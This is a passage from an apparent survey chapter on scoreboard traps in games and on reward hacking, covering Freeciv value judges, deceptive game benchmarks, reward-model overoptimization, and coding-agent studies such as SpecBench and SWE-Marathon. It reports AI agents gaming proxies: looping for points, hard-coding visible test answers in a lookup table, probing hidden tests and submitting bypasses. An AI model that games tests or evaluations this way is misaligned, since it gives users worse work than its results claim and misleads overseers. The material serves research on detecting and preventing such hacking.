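Liu and colleagues also played ten Freeciv games at each of three lengths and compared the score at every fifth turn with the final score. The average correlation was 0.81 in 60-turn games, 0.53 in 70-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games. The trap rates were 30%, 31% and 54%, respectively. These samples are small, and the replays predicted the actual result much less accurately at 80 turns than at 60. The main Freeciv sample used 120-turn games and had a trap rate of 26%, so the rate doesn't simply rise with length.

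Pairing positions from different games might also distort the result, since one player may have started in a better place. As a control, Liu and colleagues compared games that their agents had played from the same saved start against the same opponents, so the two positions at a given turn differed only because of what the agent had done. They counted pairs whose final scores differed by at least 6 points.

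| Turns | Traps, same start | Traps, different starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 23% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 18% | 11% |
| 50–69 | 22% | 4% |
| 70–89 | 10% | 2% |
| 90–119 | 7% | 1% |

From turn 30 on, traps are more common when the start is the same. When starts differ, a good start raises both the current score and the final one, so the leader usually stays ahead. Without that difference, the current score is less reliable. Comparing positions with the same start is closer to what an agent needs when it chooses between moves. But each of these games had only one ending, so luck later in the game probably accounts for some of the traps.

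### Language models mostly follow the score

Liu and colleagues gave six language models written descriptions of pairs of Freeciv positions and asked them to choose the one with the better future outcome. Each description listed every player's score, along with the gold, technologies, cities and units of the player whose position it described. The models saw each pair in both orders.

Five of the six models were frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the sixth was a small open model. The models were right on 26% to 34% of traps and 77% to 82% of other pairs, where guessing would get 50% of each. Always choosing the position with the higher current score would get every trap wrong and every other pair right, so the models were mostly choosing the higher score. If traps made up 26% of all pairs, as in the main Freeciv sample, GPT-6 Astra would be right about 69% of the time, compared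 with 74% for always choosing the higher score.

Liu and colleagues then added a warning that the visible score can mislead. The frontier models' accuracy on traps rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, to between 32% and 38%. Even this small gain is hard to interpret because the researchers retested only the trap pairs. A model that responded to the warning by choosing the lower-scoring position more often would improve on traps but get worse on the other pairs. The descriptions contained useful information beyond the score, since a small model trained on replayed outcomes ranked most of the traps correctly.

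Five models also judged positions from chess and Othello. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Model | Chess, other pairs | Chess, traps | Othello, other pairs | Othello, traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.8 | 15.7 | 84.7 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.2 | 31.5 | 81.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 35.2 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.3 | 48.5 | 79.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 81.3 |

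GPT-5.6 Sol was the best on traps in both games and the worst on other pairs. A model can do well on traps by always choosing the position with the lower current score, so a high score on traps alone is not evidence of good judgment. The average of accuracy on traps and accuracy on other pairs is a fairer measure, because a model that chose the higher score at some fixed rate, whatever the positions, would average 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average in chess, with 68%, and GPT-5.2 had the highest in Othello, with 71%. No model averaged more than 58% in Freeciv.

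Distrusting the current score helps in Othello, where the score points to the wrong position in most pairs. With the actual mix of pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol would be right about 71% of the time in Othello, slightly better than always choosing the position with fewer discs. In chess it would be right 66% of the time, compared with 84% for counting material, which none of the five models would beat.

### The value depends on who plays on

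All these results depend on the players that finished the games. Liu and colleagues used Freeciv's built-in bots at normal difficulty, a version of Stockfish that makes mistakes, and deliberately weak programs for most of the other games. The Hearts players chose their cards at random.

An average over replays depends on the policy that plays them, just as a value function does. Suppose a chess player has given up a knight for an attack that wins only with five accurate moves in a row. If a noisy engine plays each move correctly 80% of the time, it completes the attack in about a third of its games. The average may then make the sacrifice look like a mistake, although a grandmaster would win with it. Backgammon players have the same difficulty when they use replays to analyse a position, because a program that plays one type of position badly will undervalue it, however many games it plays.

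Stronger players could therefore produce higher or lower trap rates. The language models' results have the same limitation, since a model could correctly predict how an expert would do from a position and still be marked wrong because the bots did worse. The Othello result is better supported than most because it matches what experienced players teach. The 18% figure for Hearts applies to people only if they play at random.

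### Games designed around a tempting reward

Earlier researchers built games in which the easy points lead away from the best total. In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) tested 36 planning programs on such games, with ten runs on each level. The programs could use an exact model of each game to try out actions in advance, but they had little time to do so. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) reports that the platform gives a program 40 milliseconds for each tick, the game's unit of time.

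In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between two paths to an exit, one with a few coins close by and the other with more coins further away. A wall closes behind the agent, so it can't try both. On the first level, the programs took the better path in 116 of 360 runs.

Sister Saviour requires a longer plan. The agent gets 2 points for killing a hostage and only 1 for rescuing one, but rescuing all three lets it defeat enemies worth 14 points each. Only 14 of 360 runs reached the target score. Rescuing the hostages is a set-up decision, like fetching the key in Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's maze, but harder because killing them earns more points immediately.

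No program did well on every game. A simple greedy search came 33rd overall but took the better path in all ten runs on the first DeceptiCoins level, so success on a single game is poor evidence that a program looks ahead.

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, then tried a learning agent on several of the games. The agent used A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together, and learned from the screen image without a model of the rules. The researchers trained five copies of the agent for five million frames each and compared their average scores with those of six planners.

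| Agent | DeceptiCoins 1 | DeceptiCoins 2 | DeceptiCoins 3 | Invest | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* search | 3.36 | 3.54 | 1.33 | 17.53 | 604.99 |
| Greedy search | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 1.0 | 6.83 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 3.5 | 392.73 |
| NovelTS | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 298.51 |
| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 190.12 | 329.73 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10.91 | 300.73 |
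| A2C (learning) | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 | 69.6 | 228.86 |

The DeceptiCoins levels differ mainly in size. A2C learned to take the better path on the small first level but took the nearby coins on the third. An untrained agent moves at random and starts next to the easy path, so on a large level it rarely gets far enough along the better path to find the rewards there.

Such results can depend on details of the set-up. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022) rebuilt the first level, and A2C failed there. Groups of a different type of learner found the better path when each member shared experience with only some of the others. A large group in which everyone shared with everyone found the better path early but still settled on the worse one.

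### Flowers that need time to grow

In Flower, a seed is worth nothing but grows into a flower worth 10 points. After the agent collects it, a new seed starts growing. The best strategy is to leave each flower until it is fully grown.

A2C's score rose as the agent learned where the flowers were, then fell as it got faster at collecting them. It had found an efficient route past all of them and kept returning before they had time to grow. Slowing down would have helped eventually, but the agent would first have had to pass up points it could already collect.

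All the planners except greedy search scored higher. Bontrager and colleagues think this was probably because these planners were worse at reaching the flowers, which gave the flowers longer to grow. A planner can therefore score well in Flower by failing to reach the flowers early, as well as by deliberately waiting for them to grow.

### Three bankers and a superstition

In the 2019 version of Invest, the agent collects a few coins and can hand points to three bankers, who disappear and later return with more. The profit per tick is the repayment minus the investment, divided by the delay. In the 2018 version, the green banker paid back 8 points, and repayment came at a random time.

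| Banker | Investment | Repayment | Delay in ticks | Profit per tick | Discounted profit, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.067 | 0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.133 | 1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.056 | −0.95 |

Red earns twice as much per tick as green. An agent with enough points should use all three bankers as often as possible, for a combined profit of about 0.26 points per tick if it loses no time walking.

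A2C ended up using only the green banker. At first its random movements took it to all three bankers, and it scored fairly well. Then it learned that touching a banker loses points. It stopped using blue first, then red, then green, and its score dropped. Later it learned that green gives points back and started investing there again.

Discounting may explain why the agent avoided blue. Bontrager and colleagues don't give their discount factor, but *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used 0.99 with an A2C program derived from the same software. With γ = 0.99, 10 points returned after 90 ticks are worth only about 4 when the agent spends its 5, so blue is a net loss. Blue is profitable only if γ is above about 0.992. Red is profitable at 0.99, so discounting doesn't explain why the agent ignored it.

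The agent also developed a habit of running to a far corner after investing with green, waiting there for the repayment and running back to invest again. All five copies did this, though some used the top corner and others the bottom. Standing next to the banker's spot would have saved time. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate movements while a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

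The habit of walking to the corner may have helped the agent learn. Each update covered only five steps, so the agent, like OpenAI Five, had to rely on its value estimates to connect an investment with a repayment 30 ticks later. An agent that stands still while it waits has little to distinguish one moment from the next. The walk took about as long as the green banker took to repay, so the agent's location indicated how soon the points would arrive. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that on a larger board the agent might have learned to use the slower bankers too.

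### Too little search or too little experience

A2C beat five of the six planners at Invest, even with this wasteful routine. A planner starts each game fresh and has 40 milliseconds to search, so its search may reach the initial loss from an investment but not the repayment 30 or more ticks later. A learning agent can play thousands of games and slowly learn to connect the two. Return42, the planner that did best, combines search with its designers' rules of thumb and also learns during play.

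The advantage is reversed in WaferThinMints. Each of the first nine mints gives the agent a point, but the tenth kills it and deducts 20 points. A planner can detect this by searching only one step ahead. A2C had to learn from experience that the tenth mint was fatal even though the first nine were rewarding, and it averaged −6.21 points, the worst of the seven. Some of the 36 planners in the 2018 experiments also failed here, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these planners formed general rules about objects.

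More search time would help a planner whose search stops before it reaches the delayed reward, while a learning agent needs to try the less attractive option often enough to find out what follows. In the games DeceptiCoins, Flower and Invest, the designers want agents to score as many total points as possible, so an agent that takes the easy reward and finishes with fewer points is just playing badly, which is a different problem from deliberately exploiting a badly chosen reward.

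### Learning to give up the greedy move

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and language-model agents stop making greedy moves as they gain experience. One of their games was Othello on a 6×6 board, where the greedy move flips the most discs. They used search to find positions where that move is much worse than the best one, and counted how often players chose a better move than the greedy one.

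Eleven people with no recent experience of the game played at least 11 games each. They typically began to avoid the greedy move within their first ten games. Ten of the eleven players got better at finding the best move in critical positions, and seven got better at keeping their own options open while limiting the opponent's.

Guo and colleagues also tested four kinds of language-model agents that draw on earlier games without being trained on them. These agents played 128 games, many more than the people did, but their improvements were irregular and often disappeared. The human group was small, and the comparison leaves out models trained directly on the game. But the agents' difficulty was at least partly in applying what they had written down, because their notes often contained sound advice, such as to preserve mobility, and they didn't reliably check their moves against it.

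## How agents exploit a proxy reward over many steps

A player who trusts the score falls into scoreboard traps only when they come up in ordinary play, but an agent trained to maximize the score seeks them out. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts at a programming task passes every test only because the tests have a flaw, and honest attempts always fail at least one test. Someone who submits a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of submitting one that passes because of the flaw. Someone who generates 1,000 attempts and submits the one with the best test results has a 63% chance, because selecting by test results favors attempts that benefit from the flaw.

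### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the points would reflect how well the agent raced.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a shaping reward that isn't potential-based, the same fault that sent the bicycle agent round in circles.

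The agent that picked flowers too early in Flower earned less reward than it could have. The boat earned a high reward by timing its moves well and sometimes waiting, so a better learning algorithm would not have sent it to the finish line.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy reward is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. In symbols, there are two policies, π and π′, for which

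J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where *J* is the expected return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms can raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Any switch that raises the proxy return gains at least 1 point from the rewarded rooms and loses at most 1 point from the kitchen.

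The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can randomize. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected true return is 1.2 and its expected proxy return is 0.8. If it switches to always cleaning just the attic, the proxy return rises to 1 but the true return falls to 1.

The same construction shows that almost any proxy can be hacked. It mixes the best policy with the worst, choosing the best with probability λ. (If no policy is best under both rewards, the proxy is already hackable.) Every other policy has the same true return as some mixture and the same proxy return as some mixture. For cleaning only the attic, the matching λ is 1/3 on the true return and 1/2 on the proxy return, so any λ in between, such as 0.4, gives a mixture with a higher true return but a lower proxy return. A proxy is unhackable only if the two values of λ agree for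 every policy, in which case it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return, and an agent can't learn anything from it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that randomize separately at each step, and that it still holds when considering only policies that are close to the best under the proxy. With a finite list of policies, as in the robot's choice of rooms, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They conclude that designers have to limit which policies an agent can adopt, limit how hard it optimizes, or find an alternative to rewards.

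This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the definition counts reversals that are too small to matter and ones that training would never reach. An agent could exploit a hackable proxy, but most agents may never do so. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition arguably too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a threshold on the true reward instead. Its definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference. If the owner's existing packing line is the reference, the warehouse agent is reward hacking, because its new line delivers 7 intact parcels instead of 10. The correlation covers only positions that the reference policy visits. In other positions the proxy can be wrong by any amount, and a strong optimizer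 may well reach them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on this definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

### Improvement, then decline

Optimizing a flawed proxy often helps at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when it stops helping for language models. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its preferences as the true reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons.

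They tracked how far training had moved the policy from its starting point using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With *d* as its square root, the true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level when *d* is about 2.7 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain is 1 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.36 near d = 2.7. It is down to 0.98 at d = 5 and gone at d = 7.4. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout.

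A similar formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), describes *best-of-n* sampling, where the model writes *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked no better than stopping early.

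Random errors alone would not make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has a true reward 1 point above average, on average. The real gain is half the measured one, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average. The true reward falls only if optimization reaches responses where the errors follow a different pattern, such as a style that the reward model consistently overrates. This difference helps separate a score that is only misleading from one that an agent is exploiting.

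The curve also appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded models using rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. But a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. A proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks every response correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

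More data delays the decline only slightly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Doubling the gain that the data can support requires quadrupling log M, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimization to get worse with long-running agents, but their experiments, like Gao and colleagues', used single responses.

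### Hacks that need several steps

In *MONA* (2025), a step ends when the agent gets a reward or a reaction from its environment that it can take into account. Writing one response is therefore a single step, however long the response is. Padding the response because the reward model favors length is single-step reward hacking.

*Multi-step reward hacking* needs at least two steps that only work together. An agent might weaken a check and later submit faulty work that only the weakened check would accept. Weakening the check earns no reward by itself. It is a set-up decision, like fetching the key in the maze, and an agent learns it through the same credit assignment that teaches useful preparation. Training each action only on its immediate reward prevents the agent from learning it this way. The CoastRunners boat is a mild case, since hitting each target gives an immediate reward, but steering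 back around the lagoon leads to reward only once the targets have reappeared.

Longer tasks give an agent more ways to exploit a proxy reward. With three options at every step, a five-step task has 243 possible action sequences and a 50-step task has about 7 × 10²³, and a designer can check the proxy on only a few of them. Long tasks also tend to have more intermediate checks, and an agent can raise its score on each one without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Early actions can also affect later evaluation, because an agent that works for hours may alter the files, tools or records that the evaluator uses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this environment-level exploitation and regard it as the most advanced of four kinds, after exploiting surface features, shortcuts in reasoning and an evaluator's biases.

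Extra checks can make reward hacking harder, as long as the agent can't change them and they measure what the designer wants. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether having more steps makes hacking worse in practice.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied the question with 30 programming tasks. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system.

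Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, as it improves its program. It never sees the hidden tests, which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and the reference solutions pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

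Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The experiments tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several other models. An outer program ran each agent repeatedly and decided which version of the code to develop further. All the models came close to passing every visible test, but many of their programs failed hidden tests. For Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the outer program.

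The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grows by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (27 in the paper's main results). The average gap also increases with size. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

One agent was asked to write a compiler but instead stored the expected results of the visible tests in a table and looked them up. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program selected the lookup table because it compared candidates only by their visible test results.

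### How much of the gap is gaming

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues count such failures towards the gap but don't consider them deliberate.

Some of the gap between visible and hidden scores is probably due to inability. Weaker models had larger gaps because their visible scores nearly matched those of stronger models while their hidden scores were much lower. If the gap mainly measured skill at exploiting tests, we might expect stronger models to have the larger gaps. The gap also increases with program size, but larger programs are harder to write, so the increase could reflect difficulty as much as opportunity. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R²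 = 0.21).

Tests that combine features are also harder to pass, even when the agent isn't gaming them. If each feature independently works in 90% of situations, a test that needs three of them passes 73% of the time, 17 points less than a test of one feature. This effect can't easily explain gaps above 40 points when the visible pass rate is near 100%, unless the visible tests cover only the easiest situations.

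Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combine features. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together but had lacked a reason to. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that those agents couldn't make the features work together. The 28-point figure therefore combines at least two problems. Both leave the user with a program that is worse than its test results suggest, but better tests fix only the lack of incentive.

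Their earlier experiments on speeding up small programs for graphics chips are better evidence that optimization itself does damage. The agents could measure each program's speed in isolation, but the real goal was to train a whole AI model faster. The gap between success on the visible measure and on the real goal grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The tasks stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the increase. Real improvements may simply have run out sooner than apparent ones, much as in Gao and colleagues' curve.

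### Attempts that earned no reward

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' actions rather than a gap between test results, which doesn't reveal what an agent was trying to do. It gave 13 combinations of agent software and model five attempts at each of 20 large programming tasks, for a total of 1,300 attempts, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

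A language model then helped review every attempt for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent did something that looked like an exploit, such as probing the final tests for weaknesses. In 132 attempts (10.2%), it submitted work containing a clear bypass, and none of these earned any reward.

| Model | Attempts reviewed | Any sign of an exploit | Bypass submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
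| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Unlike the SpecBench gap, these rates don't fall as models become more capable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both leading models when the study began, but GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass about 50 times as often. How a developer trains a model probably affects its bypass rate more than how capable the model is.

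Desai and colleagues give three reasons why long tasks encourage agents to attempt exploits. Agents have hours to inspect their surroundings, and some exploits took more than 30 steps to build. Thorough evaluation has more parts, any of which may have a weakness. Attempted exploits also used fewer tokens, between 5% and 45% of the number used for honest work on the same task.

The defenses took a lot of effort. Before release, the researchers had other agents attack the tasks, and they fixed 12 exploits that those attacks exposed. They also kept the final tests hidden and added checks for tampering. The zero counts only exploits that the review could identify. An exploit that left no trace would look like a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as minimums.

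This test used finished models, which did not learn from the results. If a developer trained a model on similar tasks, scoring every bypass as zero would discourage cheating. With weaker checks, some bypasses would earn full reward, and training would make them more common.

### Signs before the hacking starts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed this process during training. They rewarded models for passing programming tests with three known flaws, and used a complete set of tests to measure the true reward, which was not used in training. The main model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a pass rate of 86% on the flawed tests, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

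The researchers periodically showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and what flaw might explain any difference. Two other models graded the answers. The model began to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict test results at step 47, and to explain the flaws at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of solutions at two checks in a row, began only around step 164.

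The first of these abilities is hardly a warning sign, since a good programmer also needs to know whether a solution works. The combination is more informative. Beigi and colleagues measured how often the model answered all three questions well about solutions that exploited a flaw. Some saved versions of the model did well on this measure while hacking less than 5% of the time, and 20 steps later their hacking rate averaged 37%. Versions that did poorly on it reached only 25%, even though they had started at 15% to 30%.

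Someone reading only the reasoning the model wrote while solving tasks would have missed about a third of the understanding of flaws it showed when asked directly.

The evidence comes from programming tasks with flaws the researchers already knew about, and each attempt was a single submission. It therefore covers only single-step hacking, and multi-step hacks may not give the same warning.

Beigi and colleagues also switched the reward to the complete tests for a version that was hacking 40% of the time. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but the model answered the three questions as well as before. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Some of that speed is unsurprising, because the model had already learned the exploits. But the quick return means that a low hacking rate after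 a developer repairs the tests is poor evidence that the model has forgotten the exploits.

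## Training on replayed outcomes

A designer who can save a task partway through can replay it from that point to the end several times to see what the position is likely to lead to. The designer can then reward that instead of the current score. Liu and colleagues built a training method on this idea for Freeciv, where ranking positions by score had been wrong in about a quarter of pairs. Qi reported in *CivRealm* (2024) that both reinforcement learning agents and language-model agents struggled to make substantial progress in the full game of Freeciv.

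### Save, branch and play on

The program makes eight copies of a saved position, gives each a different random seed, and lets Freeciv's built-in bots play all eight to turn 120. If the player's final scores are 14, 22, 18, 25, 20, 16, 23 and 22, the position's value, Y(s), is their average, 20, with a standard error of 1.3. Liu and colleagues call this procedure the *replay oracle*.

A replay is useful only if it restores the position accurately. Liu and colleagues therefore check that the same save, seed and actions always lead to the same state, and they discard branches that reload with the wrong opponent settings. Zhang warns that averages of replayed outcomes are unbiased only for the exact procedure that produced the continuations. In Freeciv, that procedure includes the bots, so Y(s) may differ from the position's value to the agent in training.

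VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, runs fresh rollouts throughout training, which is affordable for a mathematics solution. Valuing one Freeciv position at turn 40 takes eight games of 80 turns each. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this cost by training a language model to predict which of two positions will end better. (Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SERO*, also restore positions that their agent has reached, but an expert program then plays on and the agent learns to imitate it.)

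### A judge of pairs

The judge, called CivTelescope, is a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,800 pairs of positions. Its input is the same kind of description the frontier models received, which covers cities, units and technologies as well as scores. The correct answer for each pair is the position with the higher final score, taken from the replays or, for positions from the agent's own games, from how those games ended.

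On new games, the judge was right on 77.5% of scoreboard traps and 87.8% of other pairs. The best frontier model was right on 34.3% of the same traps. If 26% of all pairs were traps, the judge would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 74% for always choosing the higher score.

To find out how much the replays contributed, Liu and colleagues trained two more judges on the same 3,592 pairs. One learned from the replayed outcomes and the other from the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model. The first got 61% of traps right and the second 39%, not much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's own 33%. The 61% is lower than 77.5% probably because this judge had only a third of the pairs to learn from. Each result comes from a single training run, and the uncertainty ranges, 48–68% and 24–48%, just touch. But the gap is large, and a simple explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol follows the score and the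 judge trained on its answers learned to do the same.

The judge relies mostly on the parts of the description other than the scores. It got 69% of traps right with every score hidden and 11% with only the scores visible.

Comparing positions also worked better than predicting a final score for each one. A version of the model trained to predict scores was right on 52% of traps, while the judge was right on 69% of the same pairs. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores on training positions, but only 0.16 on new ones.

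Some of what the judge learned is specific to the rules it trained on. Under an older set of Freeciv rules, it got 59% of traps right, and its lead over the best frontier model was small enough to be due to chance.

### From comparisons to points

The judge gives the probability that one position will end better than another, but training needs a number for each position. Liu and colleagues get one by comparing the position with four reference positions whose final scores they already know:

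Φ(s) = Q((p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4)

Each *p* is the judge's probability that *s* will end better than one of the references. *Q* converts the average of these probabilities into points by interpolating between the references' final scores. An average of 0 corresponds to the lowest score, one-third to the second lowest, two-thirds to the second highest, and 1 to the highest.

Suppose the references finished with 10, 20, 30 and 50 points. The agent then trains settlers to found a new city, which removes two citizens from an existing city and lowers the visible score.

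| Probability of ending better than the reference that finished with | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | Average | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 25 |
| After | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 28 |

An average of 0.5 is halfway between one-third and two-thirds, so the potential is 25, halfway between 20 and 30. An average of 0.6 is eight-tenths of the way, so the potential is 28. The agent has lost visible points, but its potential has risen by 3.

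A position that is clearly better than all four references gets a potential near 50, and improving it further barely raises that potential. The references therefore have to get stronger as the agent improves. After every four updates, the program builds a new set from recent games and adopts it only if the resulting potentials still rank later games reasonably well. The choice of references can matter a lot. In one run, Liu and colleagues replaced a set that ranged from 7 to 33 points with one that ranged from 2 to 36, and the agent's training score went from slowly falling to slowly rising.

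The changes in potential then go into the advantage formula of Schulman and colleagues, with γ = 1:

Aₜ = [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + λ[Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ[R − Φ(s_T)]

*R* is the real final score and *s_T* is the last position the judge evaluates. If the potential goes from 25 to 28 to 27 and the game ends with 30 points, the first action's credit at λ = 0.9 is 3 − 0.9 + 2.43 = 4.53. At λ = 1 the intermediate potentials cancel, so the credit is 30 − 25 = 5.

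Liu and colleagues use λ = 0.9. Forty decisions before the end, the last term has a weight of only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so credit for early actions comes almost entirely from the judge. This works if the judge is accurate, but the judge is poor early in the game. Between turns 10 and 29, its potential has a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the final score.

### Late starts first, and the judge from turn 35

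The full training recipe is called CivMarshmallow. The agent, a language model with 8 billion parameters, first plays only the end of the game, starting at turn 100. Later phases start at turn 80, then turn 40, then turn 1, and each continues training the agent from the previous phase. In this reverse curriculum, the agent learns first from decisions whose results come soon, and it can already finish a game by the time it plays full ones. Each phase has 12 rounds of 64 games.

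Liu and colleagues trained other agents on the same schedule with simpler rewards. One group was rewarded only for the final score, and the other for the visible score during the game.

For full games they also tried *hybrid rewards*, which use one of the simple rewards early in each game and the judge later. The judge's weight at turn *u* is

w(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − 35) / 5))

which is 12% at turn 25, 50% at turn 35 and 88% at turn 45. The handover comes at this point because the judge's correlation with the final score rises above 0.4 in turns 30–49.

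Others change the reward during training instead of within each game. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models to plan trips that met a list of requirements. One schedule began with a detailed reward for each requirement met and ended by rewarding only complete success. This schedule worked best for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model did better with the detailed reward throughout, succeeding in 62.8% of tasks compared with 57.0% under the schedule.

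### A large gain in the middle of the game

Before and after each phase, the Freeciv agents played eight games from each of 45 new starting positions. The gain is the increase in average final score, and the table gives the mean gain over three training runs.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 |
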